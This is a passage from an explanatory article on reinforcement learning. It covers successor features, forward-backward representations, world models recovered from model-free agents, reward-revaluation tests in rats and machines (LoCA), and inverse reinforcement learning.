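This is called generalised policy improvement. When its library contains both policies from the table, the agent goes right from every cell in task B, which is optimal.

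The combined policy can also do something that no policy in the library does. In the earlier case where the exits give rewards of −4 and −2, both stored policies leave the corridor and receive one of these penalties. But in cell 1 the highest value is −1.62, for going right, and in cell 2 it is −1.46, for going left, so the combined agent walks back and forth for ever and earns 0, the best possible result here. Each value assumes that the agent will follow a stored policy to an exit after the current step, but the agent chooses again at every step and never leaves.

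Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. If the stored values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A second theorem limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the best policy for a new task with weights $w$:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_{j}\|w-w_j\|+\epsilon\right)$$

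Here $w_j$ are the weights of the tasks the agent has already solved, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the features. An agent that has solved a similar task should therefore do well on the new one. The bound can be very loose, though. If the corridor agent has solved only task A, the distance to task B is 3 and the theorem limits its loss to 60, but no policy can earn more than 2 in task B, and the agent actually loses at most 0.9.

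The method did well in Barreto and colleagues' experiments. In one, an agent moved through four rooms and picked up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for each class changed at random every 20,000 moves, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features collected more than twice as much reward per task as one that reused old policies in another way, which collected about twice as much as Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four of 12 possible targets, and its performance on the other eight improved along with its performance on those four.

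Successor features have two further limits. First, the new reward has to be a weighted sum of the features. If task C subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every move, no choice of $w$ could express it with the two features above, and the agent would need a third feature that counts moves. Second, the transitions have to stay the same, since $\psi$ already contains them. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, study environments where the transitions drift gradually, such as a floor that becomes more or less slippery. The agent has to keep relearning its successor features in these environments, and it did better when it stored several copies that learned at different speeds, so that the slow copies stabilised the fast ones.

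### Preparing for every reward in advance

With successor features, a designer has to choose the features and the policies in the library. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward representations, which learn both together before anyone supplies a reward.

The starting point is the successor measure, which records how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

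$$M^{\pi}(s'|s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_{t+1}=s'\,|\,s,a,\pi)$$

Multiplying each entry of the table $M$ by the reward in $s'$ and adding up the results gives the value of the action for any reward that depends on the state. For a robot, the full table is far too big to store, so the method approximates it with two neural networks. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent will go, and the backward network $B(s')$ summarises how it could get to $s'$. Each outputs a list of $d$ numbers, and the dot product of the two lists approximates the corresponding entry of $M$, after allowing for how common $s'$ is in the training data. The input $z$, also a list of $d$ numbers, labels a policy. Training covers a continuous range of $z$, so the library of policies is continuous.

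When a new reward arrives, the agent needs no further training. It takes $n$ states from its stored experience, scores each one with the new reward, and computes

$$z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

It then chooses the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$, or uses another network to approximate that choice when actions are continuous. Researchers call this zero-shot adaptation. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the two networks represent the successor measures exactly, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward.

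Tirinzoni and colleagues used this approach to build Meta Motivo, which controls the simulated humanoid from the planning experiment. A humanoid can move in so many useless ways that training without a reward might easily miss the useful ones, so they added a term that pulls the learned policies towards about 29 hours of recorded human motion. They tested the system on 45 movement rewards. On average it scored 61% as well as TD3, a standard model-free algorithm retrained from scratch for each reward, and a larger version reached 72%. The MPPI planner, with its perfect simulator, scored about 18% higher than the smaller version, but it needed half an hour or more, while Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds. Meta Motivo spent about seven of those seconds scoring states with the new reward, three computing $z$, and two moving.

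The scores probably understate how useful the system is. Fifty people watched clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 and judged that the two succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, but they found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases. A reward for moving forward doesn't measure how natural the movement looks, so TD3 wasn't trained to move naturally. However, Meta Motivo does poorly on movements unlike those in its recordings, such as movements on the ground, and it can't handle objects or navigate. *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on the same algorithm for another humanoid controller, which also accepts either a reward or a motion to follow and can improve further from a few trials.

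*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is six in the corridor but infinite for a humanoid. With any smaller $d$, some rewards make the error in the estimated values arbitrarily large. The size of the error is perhaps less alarming than it sounds, because scaling up a reward generally scales up the error too. The more practical problem is that the networks cannot express some rewards, and a user may not know which.

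Training is also circular, because the forward network determines the policies and the policies determine what the forward network should learn. Zheng and colleagues could not establish that this process converges. Their alternative learns the successor measure of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and improves that policy once when given a reward. Across ten simulated control domains, this simpler method scored 24% higher on average than the original.

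This is a little surprising, because one step of improvement on a fixed policy is what failed in the corridor. The difference may lie in the fixed policy, since one that has gone everywhere is a better basis for new tasks than one optimised for an old task. If the data had come from an agent moving left or right at random, one step of improvement would send it right from every cell in task B, though only narrowly in cell 1, where going right is worth 1.02 and going left is worth 1.

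### Conditions for adaptation

All these methods require the agent to have accurate knowledge of the places where the new reward leads. An agent that always started task A in cell 1 and quickly learned to leave through L may never have gone right from cell 3. Its model then has no entry for exit R, so planning cannot take it there. Training on one reward tends to leave such gaps, because the agent sees less of the rest of the environment as it gets better at its task.

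Reward-free exploration is meant to prevent this. The agent first explores without any reward, then learns what its task is. In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues showed that in a finite environment an agent can collect enough data this way to plan nearly optimally for any reward it is given later. The number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and the length of an episode. The agent aims to visit every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching and try every action there. States it can hardly ever reach matter little, because no policy could collect much reward from them.

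That approach does not carry over directly to camera images, where the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Plan2Explore, also from 2020, trains several models on the same experience and sends the agent where their predictions disagree, since disagreement suggests it has seen too little there. The agent finds those places by planning inside the models, so it can seek out areas it has not yet visited.

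Broad data may not be enough by itself. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a forward-backward agent on all 30 million steps that their system had collected, without letting the agent act, and it performed substantially worse than that system. An agent that acts during training can discover where its predictions are wrong, while one that learns from a fixed dataset may come to prefer actions whose values it has overestimated.

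The agent must also be able to score imagined states with the new reward. AlphaZero can, because its simulator produces actual board positions and a programmer can edit the rule that scores them. Its successor MuZero learns its own model, whose states are lists of numbers that need not correspond to a board, and it learns from experience to predict rewards from these numbers. A programmer who wants stalemate to count as a win can't write that rule in terms of the numbers, so MuZero has to play games under the new scoring and learn from the results.

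MuZero's model may even lack the information that the new reward needs. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) classes MuZero among the methods that learn value-equivalent models, which only have to give the right values for the agent's task. In ordinary chess, a stalemate and a draw by repetition are both worth 0, so such a model could treat them the same. It would then have to learn the difference before it could score stalemate as a win.

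An agent with a good model and a usable reward still has to recompute the values and policy it stored for the old task. Successor features are a partial exception because the agent can keep them and change only the reward weights, but it may still need to add a new policy to its library of policies.

### World models inside model-free agents

A designer may not have to build a world model explicitly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals already has one, in the sense that somebody could work out the transition probabilities from its policy alone. They present their procedure for doing this as the complement to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model,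 and their procedure finds a world model from a policy and its goals.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from any other, and with transition probabilities that never change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ is then at most

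$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, goals with 51 subgoals give an error of at most about 0.105. Reducing this bound to a tenth of its size requires goals with 5,001 subgoals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, the agent might be in a slippery corridor whose exits lead back inside, where a step right from cell 2 succeeds 80% of the time. With its first action, it must commit to one of two goals for its next ten attempts at that step, either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. If $k$ is 7, a perfect agent chooses "more than 7", which has a 68% chance. If $k$ is 8, it chooses "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. From the point where it switches, we can infer that the step's probability of success is near 0.8. An agent that didn't have this information in some form would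 choose the wrong goal too often to meet the standard.

Agents that only pursue immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be perfect at one-step goals and reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. If the goal is to reach cell 3 on the next step, the agent has to know which move is most likely to get there, but not the probability that it will.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent meets the standard on every goal, and the researchers tested what happens without it. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. The average error of the recovered model still shrank at the expected rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*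 (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. The second extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

Letcher and colleagues use values instead of choices. People normally solve the Bellman equation for the values, taking the transitions as known, but Letcher and colleagues solve it for the transitions, taking the values and rewards as known. In the corridor, this works with task A alone if we know that every move is deterministic. Going left from cell 2 has a value of 3.6, which is 0.9 × 4, so it must lead to cell 1, the cell whose value is 4. We can trace all six moves this way. A table of values mixes layout and reward, but we can separate them if we know the reward.

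This can easily fail. If both exits gave a reward of 2, cells 1 and 3 would have the same value, and we couldn't tell which of them a move from cell 2 leads to. If transitions can be random, different probabilities can also produce the same value. In task A, a 47% chance of leaving through L and a 53% chance of staying in cell 2 would also give the move a value of 3.6. Values for other rewards rule out some of these possibilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that when transitions are deterministic and there are finitely many states, the values for almost any single reward function are enough to identify the transitions. When transitions are random, values for as many reward functions as there are states are generally enough.

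In continuous environments, their theorems mostly require infinitely many goals, but the experiments needed very few. The team trained a model-free agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's values were fairly inaccurate, with an error of 0.57 on a normalised scale, but the transition model the researchers extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. They then planned with value iteration in the extracted model for goals the agent had never trained on, including one that specified particular joint speeds. The resulting policies were close to optimal. Larger networks that did better on the training goals also contained more accurate models.

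These results are encouraging for reusing model-free agents, but they don't mean that such an agent will adapt by itself. The arm's own policy would not have reached the target speeds, so Letcher and colleagues had to extract the model and then plan with it. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction. Their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The extraction method also needs access to the agent's values and reward functions, and nobody has yet tried it on very large environments or on agents that see only part of their surroundings.

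## Testing whether an agent adapts to a changed reward

An agent can have an accurate world model and still not use it when its reward changes. A revaluation test checks for this by changing the reward of one outcome and observing whether the agent behaves differently elsewhere before it has any new experience there. Psychologists ran such tests on rats long before anyone ran them on machines. They usually change the reward by making the animal hungry, thirsty or full, because this alters how much it likes a food or drink but not how the cage works.

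### Rats that wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall, a tube then delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and the third by nothing. The liquid arrived whatever the rats did. They soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

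After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. None of them had tasted the salt water since the injection, so they could not have learned that it now tasted good. Their reactions showed that it did when the researchers gave it to them later that day. The rats treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. When their salt levels recovered, most of the attraction disappeared.

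An agent that stores a single value for each cue could not do this. The salt lever had only ever led to something disgusting, so its stored value would stay negative until the agent tasted the salt again. Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain recalculates the value when the rat sees the lever. Their model adds $\log\kappa$ to the reward $r$ that the rat has learned to associate with the cue, where $\kappa$ depends on the state of the body and equals 1 if that state is the same as in training. If $r$ were −2, the lever would become attractive once $\kappa$ rose above about 7.4. But $\kappa$ has to apply to salt in particular, or the sugar lever and the third lever would have become more attractive too. So the rat must also remember that this lever signals salt, and that memory is a small piece of a world model.

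### Rats that ignored their thirst

Other rats have failed a test that looks very similar, which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described in a 2002 review. In his essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (updated January 2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain, compares that test with the salt experiment.

Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar-water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, disconnected the lever and the chain, and counted how often the rats used each. The thirsty rats didn't favour the sugar-water lever. Before training a different group, the experimenters gave those rats food and sugar-water while they were thirsty, with no lever or chain in the cage. In the final test, these rats pressed the sugar-water lever much more than they pulled the chain.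 The rats seem to have needed to drink sugar-water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good in that state.

Byrnes explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of prediction in the brain. One is a general estimate of how well things are going, which the animal learns from experience and which can reach far into the future. The other consists of predictions of specific bodily events, such as a salty taste. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to these specific predictions according to what the body needs. When the salt lever appears, the rat predicts salt, and if the rat lacks salt, the inborn circuits respond positively to that prediction without any new learning.

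On this account, the specific predictions fade quickly when there is a delay or a distraction before the outcome. The salt water arrived as the lever went back into the wall, after eight seconds. A rat that wanted sugar-water had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser, open a flap and drink. The prediction of drinking was probably too weak at the lever to trigger the inborn response to thirst, and the general estimate had never been trained on sugar-water and thirst together.

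Balleine found some good evidence in 1992 that an animal can adapt to a changed reward at one step of a task but not at another. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when they were full, but they mostly didn't open the flap to get the food. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. The smell of food behind the flap might have caused this difference, but a later experiment found that direct experience mattered less for immediate outcomes than for distant ones.

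The explanation is not settled. Byrnes notes that the salt rats had probably been slightly short of salt at some point and had probably eaten slightly salty food, so they may have generalised from experience after all. In a January 2026 update, he adds that he oversimplified, since some bodily predictions in humans seem to extend further into the future than his account allows.

He also describes a 1983 experiment that shows why a revaluation test needs a control group. Rats had access to salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, a lever opened the salt door, and the water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others, the lever opened the water door and the salt door opened by itself. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt and sealed the doors, the rats pressed the lever more if they had found more salt water in that cage. With only the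 first group, this would have looked like planning. But rats whose lever had opened the water door pressed it just as much. Being in the cage seems to have excited them into pressing the lever.

These experiments suggest that failing to adapt to a changed reward doesn't prove an agent has no world model. The thirsty rats may well have known that the lever led to sugar-water. They may have lacked the new reward, as a planner would if nobody had updated the number at exit L.

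### Separate values for separate rewards

Passing the salt test doesn't prove that an animal plans, either. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show that model-free learning is enough if the animal keeps a separate value for each kind of reward. They write the reward as a weighted sum, $r(s)=\sum_i m_i r_i(s)$, where $r_i$ might be the amount of food, water or salt and $m_i$ is how much the animal currently needs it. The animal learns each value $V_i$ from its own prediction error:

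$$\delta_i=r_i(s)+\gamma V_i(s')-V_i(s)$$

It combines the values only when it has to act:

$$V(s)=\sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

In the salt experiment, the rat would learn how much salt follows each lever, whether or not it likes salt. The injection changes $m_{\text{salt}}$ from negative to positive, so the value of the salt lever changes sign at once. The rat needs to know only the total amount of salt to expect, not which state comes after the lever.

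There is some early evidence for this in the brain. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that the responses of seven depended on whether the monkey expected juice or banana, as well as on how much it valued the reward. They also note that fruit flies adjust their behaviour to hunger and thirst without a cortex, where many researchers locate planning. However, if rats have a separate value for water, the basic version of the theory predicts that the thirsty rats would have favoured the sugar-water lever immediately. A second version, in which animals learn less about rewards they don't need at the time, might explain why they didn't. It is harder to see how this version would explain why drinking sugar-water in a cage with no lever made them press the lever later.

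Reward bases are a compact form of successor features. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, an agent with reward bases stored 108 numbers, while one with a full table of future states stored 1,296. The two did about equally well each time a different object became valuable. Both have the weakness seen in the corridor, where the stored values assumed the old policy, so new weights alone did not produce the right route. The salt experiment could not reveal this weakness because the rats received the salt whatever they did. A test for planning needs a reward change that makes a different route the best.

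### The LoCA test

In 2020, Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced such a test for machines, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). The environment has two exits, T1 and T2, with the same rewards as L and R in the corridor. A zone surrounds T1, and an agent that enters it can leave only through T1. Training has three phases.

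| | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| Phase 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 |
| Phase 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

The tester doesn't tell the agent when the reward changes. At intervals, the tester pauses the agent's learning, starts it from places throughout the environment, and compares its average return with the best possible one. The agent passes if it gets close to the best return in both phase 1 and phase 2, and fails if it does so only in phase 1. If it never learns the original task well, the result is inconclusive.

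Phase 2 is the important one, because the agent can discover that T1 now gives 1 but cannot visit the rest of the environment during training. To do well from a starting point outside the zone, it has to work out what the new reward means for places it hasn't seen since the change. In phase 3 it can go everywhere again, so even a model-free agent can relearn the task by trial and error. The original version of LoCA measured performance only in phase 3 and counted how much extra training the agent needed, but that amount depends on anything that speeds up learning, such as better exploration, as well as on planning. In the newer version, phase 3 is an optional check. An agent that does badly there may be unable to learn the second task at all, or its learning rate may have shrunk too far for it to learn anything new.

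We can run the test in the corridor by adding a one-way door from cell 2 to cell 1, so an agent in cell 1 can leave only through L. In phase 2, every training episode starts in cell 1. Here is what three agents earn from each cell after phase 2.

| Agent | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Model-based, updates only the cell it is in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
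| Model-based, updates every cell | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.60 |

The Q-learner still goes left from every cell and collects 1 at L. The agent in the middle row has the right model, but its values for cells 2 and 3 are still those from phase 1, so it moves back and forth between those cells forever, like the agent with the shallow search in task B. It therefore scores lower than the Q-learner, which has no model.

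An agent can probably adapt in this way without an internal world model, although Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, call this impossible. For example, an agent that has learned successor features by moving at random through the corridor with the door acts correctly in phase 1. In phase 2, it only has to lower the weight for L from 4 to 1 to go right from cells 2 and 3, as it should. Passing the test therefore shows that an agent can adjust its behavior in states far from the changed reward, but not that it does so by planning.

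### Two ways to waste a model

Wan and colleagues ran the test in a small grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. They compared three model-based agents that used tables instead of neural networks. All three learned the first task about equally fast, but only one adapted in phase 2.

The successful agent had a model that predicted one step ahead, and after each real move it used the model to update the value of a state picked at random from the whole grid. Another agent had the same model but updated only the state it was in, like the agent in the middle row of the corridor table. In phase 2 this agent was always inside the zone, so the values of states outside the zone never changed. Wan and colleagues think MuZero failed van Seijen's original test partly because it also computes new values only for states that the agent has visited.

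The third agent updated random states but used a model that predicted two steps ahead. Such a model has the agent's old policy built into it, because the agent's position after two steps depends on its second action. In the corridor, an agent that has learned task A and steps right from cell 2 will turn round at cell 3. Its two-step model therefore predicts that going right from cell 2 leads back to cell 2, and planning with it won't reveal that R is two moves away.

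Both failing agents mostly moved back and forth during evaluation and earned nothing, while a model-free agent kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. Scores are therefore an unreliable way to recognise model-based agents, and how fast an agent learns one task poorly predicts how well it will adapt to the next.

### PlaNet, DreamerV2 and their memories

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that use neural networks to learn a world model from images. The agents had to learn from 64-by-64-pixel images to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm onto one of two targets in opposite corners. Both agents learned the first task well but did poorly in phase 2.

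Both agents learn from a replay buffer, a large store of past experience that they sample repeatedly. In one of the two approaches the researchers tried, the buffer kept everything. It therefore still held many records of T1 from phase 1, when the reward was 4, and DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward there.

If the model predicts the average of the rewards recorded for T1, and a fraction $p$ of those records come from phase 1, its prediction is $4p+(1-p)=1+3p$. This is above 2, the reward at T2, as long as more than a third of the records come from phase 1. When Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues repeated the experiment, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, which is what the formula gives when half the records are old.

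The other way was to empty the buffer when the reward changed and refill it with 50 episodes of random movement. DreamerV2 then predicted the reward at T1 correctly but no longer predicted the rewards elsewhere correctly. Neural networks are prone to this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, because training on new examples changes parameters that older predictions also depend on. A network trained only on data from around T1 therefore gradually stops making sensible predictions about T2.

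Changing the buffer size to fix one of these failures makes the other worse. A large buffer keeps old facts that are still true along with old facts that are now false, and a small one loses both. The agent needs to forget the old reward at T1 while remembering the one at T2, and it can't use the age of a record to decide which to forget.

### Repairs

Wan and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by not using neural networks. They started from an existing version of Dyna that describes each state with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so learning about one state hardly affects the others. This algorithm still failed in phase 2, because the feature lists it planned from did not correspond to any real state. When they made it plan from states it had visited, it came close to the best possible return at several levels of randomness in a task where an underpowered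 car has to climb a hill. After they replaced the features with neural networks, the agent failed again under every setting they tried, and with longer training in phase 2 it completely forgot the reward at T2.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues modified the buffer so that, when full, it discards the oldest record from the neighbourhood of the new one, rather than the oldest record overall. When the agent sees the new reward at T1, new records soon replace the old ones from T1, but the records of T2 stay because nothing new is arriving from there.

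The agent needs some way to judge which states are neighbours. Before the main training, it moves at random and trains a network $f$ that turns each state into a list of numbers, by reducing

$$L=\sum_{(s,s',\bar S)}\left[\|f(s)-f(s')\|^2+\Big(\beta-\sum_{\bar s\in\bar S}\|f(s)-f(\bar s)\|^2\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $s'$ is one action away from $s$, and $\bar S$ is a set of other states picked at random. The first term pulls neighbouring states together, and the second keeps the others at a total squared distance of about $\beta$. The agent then treats two states as neighbours if their lists are close enough.

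With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a version of Dyna with neural networks all came close to the best return in phase 2. In the car task, the new buffer held about 30,000 records, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and the agent using it still failed. In a small grid task, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers did well for a while in phase 2, when new records of T1 outnumbered the old ones but some records from elsewhere remained. Their performance fell as the records from elsewhere disappeared, so a single test before the decline could have made them appear to have adapted.

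Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the model itself. The agent groups states by the reward they give and keeps separate records and a separate reward predictor for each group. In every run it settled on three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. When it receives a reward that doesn't fit, it works out which group the state belongs to, deletes that group's old records and retrains only that group's predictor, so the other predictors can't forget anything.

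Agents with partial models adapted much faster than those with the neighbourhood buffer in the car and grid tasks, and in the arm task with PlaNet and Dreamer. Keeping three complete models took three times the memory and computing time, but a version that shared most of one network needed about as much as an ordinary agent. Results were similar when Alver and colleagues made the test harder by adding random noise to the rewards and, in one version, making the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2, so that the transitions changed too.

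The repairs show that agents with neural networks can pass, which was in doubt after the 2022 results, but not that the problem is solved in general. Grouping states by reward works when two places give a reward and everywhere else gives zero, but it is less clear how to group them if every state had a slightly different reward. The neighbourhood buffer works only if random movement reaches most of the environment, which is unlikely in a large one. The arm also needs only about 25 actions on average to reach a target, so these tests require little planning. All three studies use closely related tasks and share an author, so an independent test on a longer task would be more convincing than another success with the arm.

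MuZero and PlaNet date from 2019 and DreamerV2 from 2020. Their failures are best read as evidence about particular ways of storing experience and updating values, so newer agents need their own tests. An agent that still learns from one large buffer might well fail too, even if it scores well on a single task.

### Language-model agents

With a language-model agent, phase 2 can be a one-sentence message about the new objective instead of a period of training. As with training, the message should change the reward of one outcome, and the tester should look at decisions that the message doesn't mention.

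Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company. One supplier has offered the best discount for months, and the agent has chosen its delivery slots, storage space and packaging to suit that supplier. The agent then receives a message that the discount has ended. It could easily switch suppliers on the next order, so a better test is whether it also changes the storage it books for next month.

Asking the agent to state its new objective is not enough, because a model can reason correctly about a new rule and still not act on it, as Co and Konuganti found with atomic chess. The agent's context, the text it can read while it works, may also cause a problem like that of the replay buffer. It can contain hundreds of earlier decisions that suited the old objective, and deleting them may remove facts about the suppliers that are still true.

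Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. The first is with a fresh agent that receives only the new objective. If it also does badly, the task is too hard, and the change of objective didn't cause the failure. The second is with an agent that works for just as long under its original objective. Over a long task, an agent's behaviour may move away from its objective even when nobody has changed that objective, which researchers call goal drift. An agent that happens to drift towards the new objective would seem to have adapted.

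### A checklist for running the test

1. Choose a change to one outcome's reward that alters the best action in many other states. Work out the best policy before and after the change to make sure.
2. Train the agent until it is close to the best return on the old reward. If it never gets there, stop, because the test can't give a verdict.
3. Decide how the agent will learn of the new reward, by being told or by experiencing it. The thirsty rats failed for want of that experience, so make sure the agent has actually received the information.
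4. Keep the agent away from the rest of the environment after the change. Pause its learning whenever you evaluate it, and start it from places it hasn't visited since.
5. Compare its return with the best possible one and with that of a model-free agent, and look at where it goes. An agent that heads for the old goal has a different fault from one that shuttles.
6. Evaluate it repeatedly, since an agent can adapt and then forget.
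7. Look at the rewards its model predicts, if you can. A wrong value at the changed outcome suggests old data, and wrong values elsewhere suggest forgetting. If both are right, suspect the planning.
8. Include a control in which the action never led to the changed outcome. If behaviour changes just as much there, the agent has not connected the action to the outcome.
9. Finally, train the agent on the new reward everywhere. If it still does badly, it may be unable to learn the new task at all.

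## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Before an agent can plan for a new reward, someone has to express the objective in numbers, which is hard for many tasks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A good driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng both drive competently but doubt that they could write down the right weights for these factors, and it is much easier to show someone how to drive.

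### The procedure

IRL methods differ in their mathematics, but most of them go through the same steps:

1. Choose the features that the reward may depend on. In the corridor, these could be leaving through L and leaving through R.
2. Choose a model of how the demonstrator acts, which links rewards to behaviour. She might always take the best action, or only tend to.
3. Fit the reward by adjusting the weights on the features until the model explains the recorded behaviour as well as possible.
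4. Solve for the policy that this reward implies.
5. Compare that policy with the recordings, and return to step 3 if they differ.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most IRL algorithms as alternating between two coupled steps, which correspond roughly to steps 3 and 4. An algorithm may have to repeat step 4 for every new guess at the reward, and this usually takes most of the computing time.

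How well the agent learns depends on the choice of features as well as the algorithm. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried reward. It needed fewer demonstrations when they specified those regions in advance. If the features leave out part of the true reward, the agent's loss grows at most in proportion to the largest value of the missing part. Levine, Popović and Koltun's method, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, depends less on this choice because it estimates how relevant each feature is and allows the reward to be a nonlinear function of the features instead of a weighted sum.

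### A demonstrator who never errs

Ng and Russell's first algorithms assume that the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ is optimal and that the observer knows all of it. No alternative action can then be better than hers, so $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))\ge Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for every state and action. For a fixed policy, values are weighted sums of rewards, which makes these inequalities linear in the unknown reward. Since many rewards satisfy them, Ng and Russell pick the one that maximises

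$$\sum_{s}\Big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-\max_{a\ne\pi(s)}Q^{\pi}(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{s}|R(s)|$$

with every reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The first sum measures how much worse the next-best action is in each state. The second penalises large rewards, and a bigger $\lambda$ sets more of them to zero. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

In task A of the corridor, the demonstrator goes left from every cell. Write $x$ for the reward at L and $y$ for the reward at R, and assume that all other moves earn nothing. Her policy is optimal if $x\ge 0$ and $y\le 0.81x$, and the quantity to maximise works out as

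$$1.171x-y-\lambda(|x|+|y|)$$

If $R_{\max}$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is below 1, the inferred rewards are 4 at L and −4 at R. If $\lambda$ is between 1 and 1.171, they are 4 at L and 0 at R, and if it is larger, both are 0. The true rewards were 4 at L and 2 at R. A large penalty at R widens the gap between left and right in cell 3 and is consistent with the recordings.

When the observer has only recorded trajectories and not the whole policy, Ng and Russell use a version that replaces the table of rewards with weighted features, as The Gradient's introduction explains. But all the versions assume optimal behaviour. Suppose a woman starts in cell 2 every day and walks straight out through L on seven days out of ten and through R on the other three. Her behaviour is optimal only if the two exits are worth exactly the same to her, which seems an odd conclusion when she clearly prefers L.

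### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng give up on finding the true reward and look for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R=w\cdot\phi$, and define a policy's feature expectations as

$$\mu(\pi)=E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\right]$$

The feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ are its successor features averaged over the starting states. The policy's value is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's has the same value, whatever the weights $w$ are. If the two policies' feature expectations are $\epsilon$ apart and $w$ has length at most 1, their values differ by at most $\epsilon$.

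The algorithm starts with a collection containing one arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy in the collection by the largest margin. It then solves for the best policy under those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below $\epsilon$. In a simpler version, the new weights are the difference between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the closest point found so far.

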